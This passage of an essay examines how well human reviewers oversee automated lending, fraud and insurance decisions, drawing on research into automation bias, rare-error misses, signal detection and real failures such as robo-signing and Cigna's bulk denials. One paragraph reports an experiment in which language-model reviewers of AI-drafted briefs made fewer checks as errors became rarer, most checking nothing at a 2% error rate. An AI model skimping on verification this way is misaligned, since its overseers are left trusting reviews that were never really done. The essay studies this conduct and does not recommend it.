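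According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final report of 15 October contains 12 voluntary practices that firms can adapt to their size and exposure. But the Board became stricter about AI agents. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that the Board called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. So the Board still wants humans to approve individual actions, but only those risky enough to justify it.

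Data-protection law is concerned instead with the individual applicant. An applicant whom the software wrongly refused gains nothing from learning that 99% of its decisions are right, or that a senior manager is accountable for the rest. The applicant wants a person to look at the file. Article 22C in Britain and the Consumer Credit Directive in the EU give applicants a right to this, whatever the lender's average performance.

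An individual claim to human review helps only the people who use it. Suppose 5% of the 400 wrongly refused parents request a review and the reviewers correct every case. Twenty parents get their loans and 380 do not. A manager who found the faulty rule and reran the refusals would help all 400. When many cases share a fault, responsibility for the process protects applicants better than their individual rights do. A small sample will almost certainly miss a one-off fault, such as a stranger's debt on someone's credit file, so a request from the applicant may be the only remedy. Wrongly approved fraudsters will not ask for a review, and neither will customers who never learn of a money-laundering alert.

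The two duties can support each other if the lender keeps good records. The ICO advises firms to analyse the results of requested reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may point to a problem with the system. In the example, 20 parents would appear among the month's 400 requests, compared with about 8 in the random sample. The lender cannot estimate an error rate from the requests, because the people who make them are not typical, but the requests might expose the rule sooner.

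### Showing that the reviewer did the work

Most of the ICO's criteria concern the reviewer's authority, training and influence, and the timing of the review. A firm can get all of these right and still have reviewers who barely read the file. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that firms apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The Financial Stability Board's draft deals with this more directly because it covers reviewers' incentives as well as their ability and authority. It suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. A reviewer whose bonus depends on files closed per hour has a reason not to use their authority to override. The draft also suggests giving monitoring after launch to staff who did not build the system, and tracking overrides to learn about both the software and the reviewers. For AI agents, it recommends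 investigating people who consistently approve the agent's recommendations without changes, which it calls rubber-stamping, as well as overrides frequent enough to suggest that the agent itself is going seriously wrong.

A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence that a reviewer is not reading the files. If four employees share the lender's random sample, each reads 500 files a month containing about five errors. A reviewer who recognises 60% of errors will override three decisions on average, an approval rate of 99.4%. In about one month in twenty, that reviewer will by chance find no errors, and a supervisor looking only at approval rates could not tell that reviewer from a colleague who approved everything unread.

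The ICO proposed a better test in 2019. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says firms should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system *and* cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions may then count as solely automated, even if the firm has formally assigned a human to make them. To pass, a reviewer needs a record made at the time, for instance of which documents they opened, what income they calculated and why they accepted the score. This record takes a few minutes per file and is hard to fake quickly. However, it shows only that the reviewer looked at the file, and they may still have accepted a wrong figure.

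## Why reviewers pass errors that are in front of them

In the running example, the lender's reviewers pass 8 of the 20 errors in their random sample, even though they have the files open.

Psychologists have studied misses like these for decades, mostly in cockpits, hospitals and airport security. They distinguish automation bias from two other causes. *Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and it occurs even without automation. Someone who reviews loan decisions may face all three at once, because a good lending system seldom errs and shows its conclusion on the screen.

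### Monitoring a system that seldom fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiment on complacency. Forty people flew a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine noticed substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one.

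The effect depended on people having other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that an analyst who clears alerts between phone calls is more likely to miss errors than a quality team that only reads files. But this extrapolates from participants who watched a display for two hours to teams that read documents for years, and later research has found that people also rely too much on automation when they have only one task.

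American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals on which human factor most threatened their AI safety framework. Automation bias was the most common answer, at 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives at 27%. The survey measured bankers' concerns and did not count missed errors.

### Accepting the recommendation

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the same design. Eighty students tracked a target, followed a map and watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, and half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and on six others its recommendation contradicted the instruments. Skitka told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong and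 that the instruments never were.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Researchers call these omission errors. The aided students also made commission errors, following 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations on average. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. The students believed that the aid announced events correctly about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it.

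Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided group. Likewise, a lender could make fewer mistakes after automating even if its reviewers miss most of those that remain.

Both kinds of error can occur in lending. A reviewer makes an omission error if the software raises no warning about a doubled income and the reviewer does not look at the payslip. A reviewer makes a commission error by agreeing with a "refuse" on the screen when the bank statements support approval.

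Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in 2010 and concluded that the two overlap. In both, people pay too little attention to evidence that could contradict the system. They may skip the evidence or look at it without taking it in. The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and found that practice or instructions alone did not remove them.

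The effects of AI advice have varied widely in size across recent experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again with an AI estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone became wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone became right after seeing a correct one. Across all the images, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI.

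The 7% rate from Rosbach and colleagues can't be compared directly with a result from Biro and colleagues (2025), cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), because the two figures have different denominators. In Biro's study, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that the researchers had planted. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assisted assessments, including those in which the AI was right, and counted only experts who had first been right on their own. Dividing by all cases also makes the lender's error rate look low. Its reviewers accept 8 wrong decisions in 2,000 files, which is 0.4% of files but 40% of the errors. Anyone who sees a low rate of automation bias in a vendor's report should check which denominator it uses.

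Checking does not always help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave non-specialists long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Afterwards they were more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. One explanation is that people look for evidence that supports the answer they already have. A reviewer who wonders about a high income may look up the employer, find that it exists and feel reassured, although that does not confirm the salary.

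The evidence for automation bias is strong in aviation and medicine, even among trained professionals. The size of the bias in a given review team is much less certain, because it depends on how hard the recommendations are to verify and how often they are wrong.

### When errors are rare

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that rarity alone makes people miss things more often. Volunteers looked for a tool among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a version with luggage X-rays. Observers missed about 20% of guns and knives when the weapons were in 20 of 40 bags, and about 40% when the same weapons were in 20 of 1,000.

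Laboratory volunteers know that their mistakes won't harm anyone, so Wolfe and Karla Evans repeated the test at a Boston breast-screening service. With the radiologist Robyn Birdwell, they added 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload at one or two a week. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the readers missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they saw the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The images and the expertise were the same, so the difference came from the setting, mainly from how often cancer appeared.

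Reviewers' ability to catch an error may depend on how rare that type of error is. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in which players looked for forbidden items in luggage. Of the 78 items, 30 appeared in less than 0.15% of searches. Players found these only 27% of the time, but found items that appeared in more than 1% of searches 92% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At the lender, 1% of all decisions are wrong, but the 400 wrongly refused parents account for only 0.4% of decisions, and a stranger's debt on a credit file is rarer still. Reviewers may remain poor at spotting these unusual mistakes even after they become good at spotting common ones.

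*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways rarity can cause misses. People may stop searching sooner, demand more evidence before calling something a target, or pay less attention to the features that mark one. A loan reviewer might correspondingly leave the payslips unopened, see that two income figures differ but assume a harmless reason, or never think to look at parental allowance.

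Having several people review the same item does not necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew beforehand what share was cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting corrects mistakes when each voter is right more often than wrong. If each voter is independently right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* when *p* is below one half. Epping and colleagues also tested remedies in a field experiment on a labelling platform.

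Some studies challenge the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses that people can correct if they get the chance. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no prevalence effect in a fairly easy medical-image task, even among novices. The effect is well established for difficult visual searches, including those by trained radiologists and airport screeners. Applying it to financial files is an inference, because a loan reviewer compares figures across documents rather than scanning a single image.

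### How much evidence a reviewer demands

Signal detection theory helps explain why reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It distinguishes between a person's ability to tell sound cases from wrong ones and their willingness to object.

Suppose that a reviewer forms an overall impression of how suspicious each file looks, and that we can represent it as a number. The numbers for correct files vary because some contain odd but innocent figures. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. Wrong files look more suspicious on average but vary by the same amount. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, or *d*′ ("d prime"). At *d*′ = 0 the reviewer does no better than chance. At *d*′ = 2 the two groups differ clearly but still overlap, so some correct files look more suspicious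 than some wrong ones.

The reviewer must also choose a cut-off and object to every file above it. Psychologists call the cut-off the *criterion*. A lower one catches more errors but also produces more false alarms, which are objections to sound decisions. If suspicion follows a bell curve in both groups, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is

cut-off = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) × ln(odds that a file is sound × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

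where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a reviewer with *d*′ = 2. If half the files are wrong and both mistakes cost the same, the expression in brackets is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best cut-off is 1, halfway between the two averages. If 1% are wrong, the odds that a file is sound are 99 to 1 and the best cut-off rises to 3.3. The average wrong file, at 2, is now well below it.

| Reviewer with *d*′ = 2 | Half the files wrong, equal costs | 1% wrong, equal costs | 1% wrong, a miss costs 20 times a false alarm |
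|---|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Detection rate | 84% | 10% | 58% |
| False alarms among sound files | 16% | 0.05% | 3.6% |
| Errors found in 2,000 files | 841 of 1,000 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Sound decisions challenged | 159 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,980 | 71 of 1,980 |

The reviewer who finds 2 of 20 errors is not lazy or incompetent. With a cut-off of 1.0, the same person would find 17 but also challenge 314 sound decisions, raising the total of misses and false alarms from 19 to 317. If a miss and a false alarm really are equally bad, it is rational to pass nearly everything.

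Real people do not adjust this far. The Boston readers' detection rate fell only from 88% to 70%, while the ideal reviewer's fell from 84% to 10%. The readers may have treated a missed cancer as far worse than a false alarm, or may simply have adjusted less than the ideal reviewer would. Their detection rate still moved in the expected direction, and Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that low prevalence typically reduces false alarms along with correct detections, as a higher cut-off would.

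When errors are rare, reviewers miss more of them, but the effect is smaller for easy errors. At *d*′ = 4, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, an ideal reviewer's detection rate falls only from 98% to 80% when the share of wrong files drops from half to 1%. This may be why the easy medical-image task showed no prevalence effect. At *d*′ = 1, the ideal reviewer finds practically none of the errors when 1% of files are wrong. A detection rate averaged over all errors can therefore hide the fact that reviewers catch most obvious errors but almost no subtle ones.

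The theory also implies that reviewers should detect different shares of the errors in the random sample and in the 2,000 least-confident decisions, though the running example used 60% for both. In the low-confidence sample, 7.5% of decisions were wrong. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer with *d*′ = 2 should detect about 89% of the errors there, compared with 58% in the random sample. A lender that measures its reviewers' detection rate on risky cases and applies it to a random sample will probably overestimate how many errors they catch in that sample, and so underestimate the system's error rate.

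Sensitivity depends on how much the reviewer checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests this with a language model that checked company briefs drafted by AI, each with twelve figures. The model caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup in the original accounts, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. When the experimenters told the model the true error rate and let it choose how many lookups to make, it checked more as errors became more common. At a 2% error rate, three in four of these AI reviewers checked nothing. The experiment is not evidence about people, but it shows that a reviewer can check less because errors are rare, even without the phone calls and long shifts that distract human staff.

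### Whose costs count

In the formula, the cost of a miss is the cost to whoever sets the cut-off, which in practice is the reviewer. A wrongful refusal may leave the applicant without a home, but the reviewer who lets it through will probably never hear of it. Objecting, however, means writing a justification, falling behind on the day's files and perhaps arguing with a manager. If a miss is half as bad for the reviewer as a false alarm, the best cut-off for someone with *d*′ = 2 rises to 3.6, and the detection rate at a 1% error rate falls to about 5%.

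The lender's reviewers are assumed to catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 1% of sound decisions, which corresponds to a *d*′ of about 2.6. Their cut-off for objecting would be ideal if a miss cost about seven times as much as a false alarm, but the true ratio may be far higher. Suppose an objection leads only to a $10 second look by a colleague who always gets the answer right, while a missed error costs $1,000. The ratio is then 100, and the same reviewers should object much more readily, flagging 90% of the errors and about 200 sound files in the 2,000.

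A manager might not welcome this, because even with the best cut-off for the costs in the last column of the table, about six in seven objections concern sound decisions. If the manager judges reviewers by how often their objections prove right, the reviewers will learn to object less often.

Incentives can only partly offset rarity. In an experiment reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones faster and more accurately. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

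### Hurry, tiredness and a score on the screen

Rosbach and colleagues put half of each expert's images under a ten-second countdown, the same time that the bank in an earlier example allows for each loan. Experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The wrong answers they accepted under the countdown were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it, but with so few cases this difference is only suggestive. There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure, but others found less. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a long queue, so there is little reason to expect these numbers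 to hold in a loan department.

The evidence for decision fatigue, the idea that judgement deteriorates after many decisions, is weaker. The best-known study, by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso in 2011, found that favourable rulings by Israeli parole boards fell from about 65% to nearly zero during a session and recovered after a break. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, as prisoners without lawyers tended to come last. Experiments on vigilance show that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, but those signals appear only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. The same is true of a loan file, so a tired reviewer can look again but may not want to.

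A displayed score can influence reviewers who don't intend to defer to it. *Anchoring* is a number's influence on later estimates. Rosbach and colleagues estimated how the experts' final answers depended on their own earlier estimate and on the AI's. When the AI's estimate was ten points higher, the final answer was about 4.4 points higher, compared with about 5.5 points for the same increase in the expert's own estimate. The AI's influence weakened when its advice was poor but did not disappear. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

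Giving weight to a second opinion is often sensible, and the average of two independent, equally good estimates is usually better than either alone. But a quality reviewer's job is to find out whether the software was wrong. If the software scores an applicant at 85 and a reviewer who would have said 55 settles on 70 and approves the loan, the reviewer has done so without ever deciding to trust the score. This shift toward the software's estimate should carry over fairly well to credit files, though its size may differ, because estimating a percentage with a machine's figure in view is close to what a credit analyst does.

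### Losing the skill to judge

The explanations so far assume that the reviewer could recognise the error with enough attention and a low enough cut-off. That ability may decline once software takes over the routine cases. Aviation researchers raised this concern early. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, a US Navy report, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues noted that automation may weaken pilots' awareness of their systems and their ability to return to manual control.

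Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients may account for part of the drop.

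Skill loss in lending is still mostly an extrapolation, but the way referral works makes it plausible. The lender's analysts decide only borderline applications. An analyst hired this year may never have approved an ordinary salaried applicant or refused a hopeless one, and so may have little sense of what a normal file looks like. Yet the quality sample contains only green and red cases. If such an analyst joins the quality team with a *d*′ of 1.5 instead of 2, the detection rate at a 1% error rate falls from 58% to 38%, even if a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm and the analyst uses the best possible cut-off.

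## Evidence from lending, fraud and claims work

Research on loans, fraud and insurance claims only partly supports the findings from cockpits and hospitals. In some experiments, people who could override an algorithm ignored its good advice or failed to correct its largest mistakes, but in others their overrides made the lender money. How often people disagree with the software seems to matter less than which cases they disagree on. In the running example, where 1% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who overrode decisions at random would reverse, on average, 99 correct decisions for every error corrected.

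### Disagreement that misses the errors

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 members of the public first played the part of applicants. They did timed sums, and they also received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much of it to repay. The researchers then showed 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany twelve pairs of applicants each and asked them to pick one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their picks had performed.

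About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI trained without data on gender or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and generic AI systems equally often, but relied little on either. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system throughout. The advice still influenced their decisions. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while with the generic AI they discriminated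 against women. The fair AI did not remove their bias about nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is good, and report that they did not observe automation bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. A high override rate does not prove that reviewers are catching errors, since these participants rejected the AI's clear favourite nearly half the time and still let its bias through. The setting was artificial, though, as the bankers earned €4.40 on average and could not ask an applicant for a payslip.

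A smaller experiment, described in Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a Human in the Loop*, directly measured whether people correct the worst mistakes. In it, 292 students at ETH Zurich used short personal profiles to predict how other people had done in a maths test. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers had chosen estimates that were almost identical. When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% preferred the model. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points and they felt more confident, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller adjustments.

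The students were predicting maths results, which is not a financial task, and they had no stake in anyone's loan. They also had little information beyond the profile, so they could not reliably tell large errors from small ones. A quality reviewer who sees only the credit model's input fields has much the same problem.

### Fraud analysts with a score on the screen

Two experiments tested professionals on the kind of work they normally do. Both used the same three fraud analysts and real payments to an online retailer. As with yellow loan applications, the analysts see only the payments that the retailer's model neither approves nor rejects itself. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, used a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating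 Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), a joint project of Feedzai and Carnegie Mellon University, used the true share among the payments analysts see, 15%. It also let analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they would at work.

In both experiments, the analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation listing the six features that most influenced the score. The ranges in the last row cover three ways of producing explanations.

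| What analysts saw | Correct, 50% fraud | Fraud caught, 50% fraud | Seconds per case, 50% fraud | Correct, 15% fraud | Fraud caught, 15% fraud | Seconds per case, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 36% | 60 | 77% | 49% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 45 | 82% | 49% | 51 |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 38–41% | 58–67 |

The score seems to have done harm in the first experiment, where it made analysts faster but left them no more accurate than guessing. In the second, analysts with the score blocked fewer legitimate payments and stopped the same share of fraud. The second experiment deserves more weight because it used 500 payments per condition, against 200 or 300 in the first, and came closer to the analysts' normal work. Still, only three analysts took part, and they went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice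 may account for some of the improvement.

The gain in accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because if 15% of payments are fraudulent, an analyst who approves every one unread is right 85% of the time, which is better than any figure in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions, treating a missed fraud as a much worse error than blocking a legitimate customer. The loss was 9.5% with data alone and 8.9% with the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score saved this retailer time but did not clearly improve its decisions.

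Part of the time saved came from greater confidence. With the score, analysts sent 2.2% of payments to a senior colleague, down from 5.9%, and said they were sure of 24% of their decisions, up from 12%. Adding explanations made them even more confident, but it also slowed them down and did not improve their performance. They did about equally well with meaningless explanations, such as the last two digits of an internet address. They rated these explanations as poor but did not escalate more cases. A firm that asks its reviewers whether explanations are helpful may therefore get a favourable answer even if the explanations do not improve performance.

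The analysts missed about half the fraud even at the true fraud rate. The lender's reviewers are assumed to do slightly better, with a detection rate of 60%. They have fifteen minutes per file instead of about one, but far fewer than 15% of their cases contain errors.

### Lenders whose judgement helped

A firm that delivers goods and lets the customer pay later is making a loan, called trade credit. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a field experiment with 428 such lenders on a platform that scored customers with a neural network and recommended a credit limit for each. The researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower the limit, and told them to use it for their "expertise and private information". Lenders with the slider departed further from the model's recommendations, and their portfolios improved more than the other lenders' did, as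 measured by customers' later payments and credit scores.

The improvement in credit risk came only from very opaque customers, private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with social media accounts. When lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more future orders. They may have deliberately accepted the extra risk to win sales, which the model did not consider. The experiment was short, and Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

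*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. An AI model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. One of 24 loan officers then met online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee handling the application, and made the final decision. The researchers estimate that loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan under the officers' terms and would have earned 12,109 under the AI's, so the officers added about 9%.

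Despite that average gain, the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans. They did better when their notes recorded information from the meeting, such as a family's willingness to support the business or the reason for a lawsuit. They did worse during peak hours, with borrowers from their own home town, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. The 9% is also an estimate, because nobody observed how borrowers would have repaid under the AI's terms. The researchers assumed that they would have defaulted just as often, although the officers approved credit lines 27% larger on average. Loan size accounts for most of the difference in profit, so some of the gain may come simply from lending more to people who mostly repaid.

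In another field experiment, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. They varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate and the gain came from a small number of cases. Evaluators tended to override it at the right time when its stated reasons contradicted each other. Seeing the reasons made their overrides more accurate but not much more frequent, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

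Explanations helped these evaluators but not the fraud analysts. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang offer a possible reason from a field experiment at an Asian microloan company. Evaluators there made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Explanations may be useful mainly when reviewers can check them against a full file. The fraud analysts also had detailed files, so this can't be the whole reason, but they had about a minute per payment and may not have had time to check.

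### Why people help in some cases and not in others

These studies differ most consistently in whether the person knew something the software did not. The trade creditors did best with customers about whom little public data existed, and the Chinese officers did best when they learned something in the meeting. HIIG gives the example of property offered as alternative collateral, which German credit systems overlook but an analyst can take into account. By contrast, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose between applicants using the same characteristics the AI had, and they did not earn more with its help than without it.

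Complexity alone is a poor reason to send a case to a person. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared human and algorithmic underwriting of car loans in a randomised experiment. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. This is a problem for referral, which often sends people those loans. A case can be hard because there is a lot of data to combine, which software does well, or because the data lacks an important fact, which a person may be able to get by phone. A confidence score does not always show why a case is hard.

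Older evidence was more favourable to loan officers. James Wang, in *Should credit checks be automated?*, studied about 32,000 borrowers of a Chinese lender from 2010 to 2013. The average officer, who saw the whole file including references and notes, added about $35 profit per loan compared with an algorithm that used only hard data, and cost the lender about $11. Officers added this profit even though the algorithm had more than 700 data points per borrower and an unfair advantage, since it was given data on who had repaid. But the lender in Chen and colleagues' study now collects over 20,000 variables, and there are probably fewer things that only a person can find out.

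Another difference is that a trade creditor learns within weeks or months whether a customer has paid. Participants in the European study complained that in their jobs they never learned how well they or the AI had done, and asked for guidance on when to override it. The lender's quality reviewers get less feedback than a loan officer, because a refused applicant has no repayment record that could prove the refusal wrong.

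Incentives also matter, but strengthening them does not always help. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to count the quality of approved loans explicitly in its officers' evaluations. Afterwards, officers made better use of what they learned in meetings. Personal ties and approval targets did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more damage. In the car-loan experiment, people underperformed the algorithm by the most near the underwriting thresholds where their own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

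Human involvement can also be worthwhile without making decisions more accurate. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. According to the paper's abstract, the banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it, especially when the decision was risky, which left them better off. This benefit arose because customers found the advice more persuasive, so a bank could not count it as evidence that its staff catch the AI's mistakes.

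No single study compared the effects of information, feedback, incentives and time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. In most of the favourable studies, people also decided every case before it took effect, rather than checking a sample of finished decisions. The studies still suggest that the lender should give its quality team the original documents, permission to contact the applicant, enough time to use both, and later feedback on how their corrections turned out.

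### Mortgage affidavits

Each officer in Chen and colleagues' study approved an average of 66 loans a month. In four well-documented failures, people signed off on far more cases than that, or nobody reviewed the cases at all.

In many US states, a lender that wants to repossess a home must give the court a sworn statement of what the borrower owes. The signer is supposed to have checked the facts. In 2010 an employee of GMAC Mortgage testified in *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury*, a foreclosure case in Maine, that he signed thousands of these documents a month. According to other testimony, the number was about 10,000. At 150 working hours a month, that is 54 seconds for each. Outside lawyers had prepared the statements, and he did not check most of what he swore to. The press called the practice "robo-signing".

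A lawyer defending a homeowner exposed it by asking the employee under oath what he did before signing. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September, and other large lenders soon halted foreclosures too. In their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), federal bank regulators examined 14 mortgage servicers and found that signers often had not checked the documents themselves. The borrowers in the files they sampled were seriously behind on their payments, but a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead. Decisions made under nominal oversight can still be right, but the signature gives no protection against the wrong ones.

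### Medical claims

The health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to compare the test or procedure on a claim with a list of illnesses for which Cigna considered that treatment acceptable. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. If that doctor had spent 150 hours that month solely on those claims, this would have allowed nine seconds for each.

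Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records and signed denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one told the reporters. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled. The company called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said it had built the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and disputed that doctors denied claims without examining them. It also pointed out that it reviewed the claims after patients had received the care.

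The patient whose case opened the investigation was a doctor. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna had estimated that only 5% would appeal a PXDX denial. When so few people appeal, most mistakes go uncorrected, as with the parents the lender wrongly refused.

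The records do not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. A congressional letter to Cigna, also covered by ProPublica, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for certain refusals to authorise treatment in advance. That is a different process, so the bulk denials may have a different reversal rate.

Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that it had failed to give insurance claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025, the federal judge in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* dismissed some of their legal claims and allowed others to proceed. The ruling did not establish that Cigna had broken the law.

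### A backlog of laundering alerts

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had software that flagged suspicious transactions but too few people to review the alerts. *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc* (2023), an order by the New York State Department of Financial Services, records that the exchange had 25 times as many monthly transactions in November 2021 as in January 2020. By the end of 2021, more than 100,000 alerts were waiting for review, many of them months old. Coinbase had known about some of its compliance problems since at least 2018.

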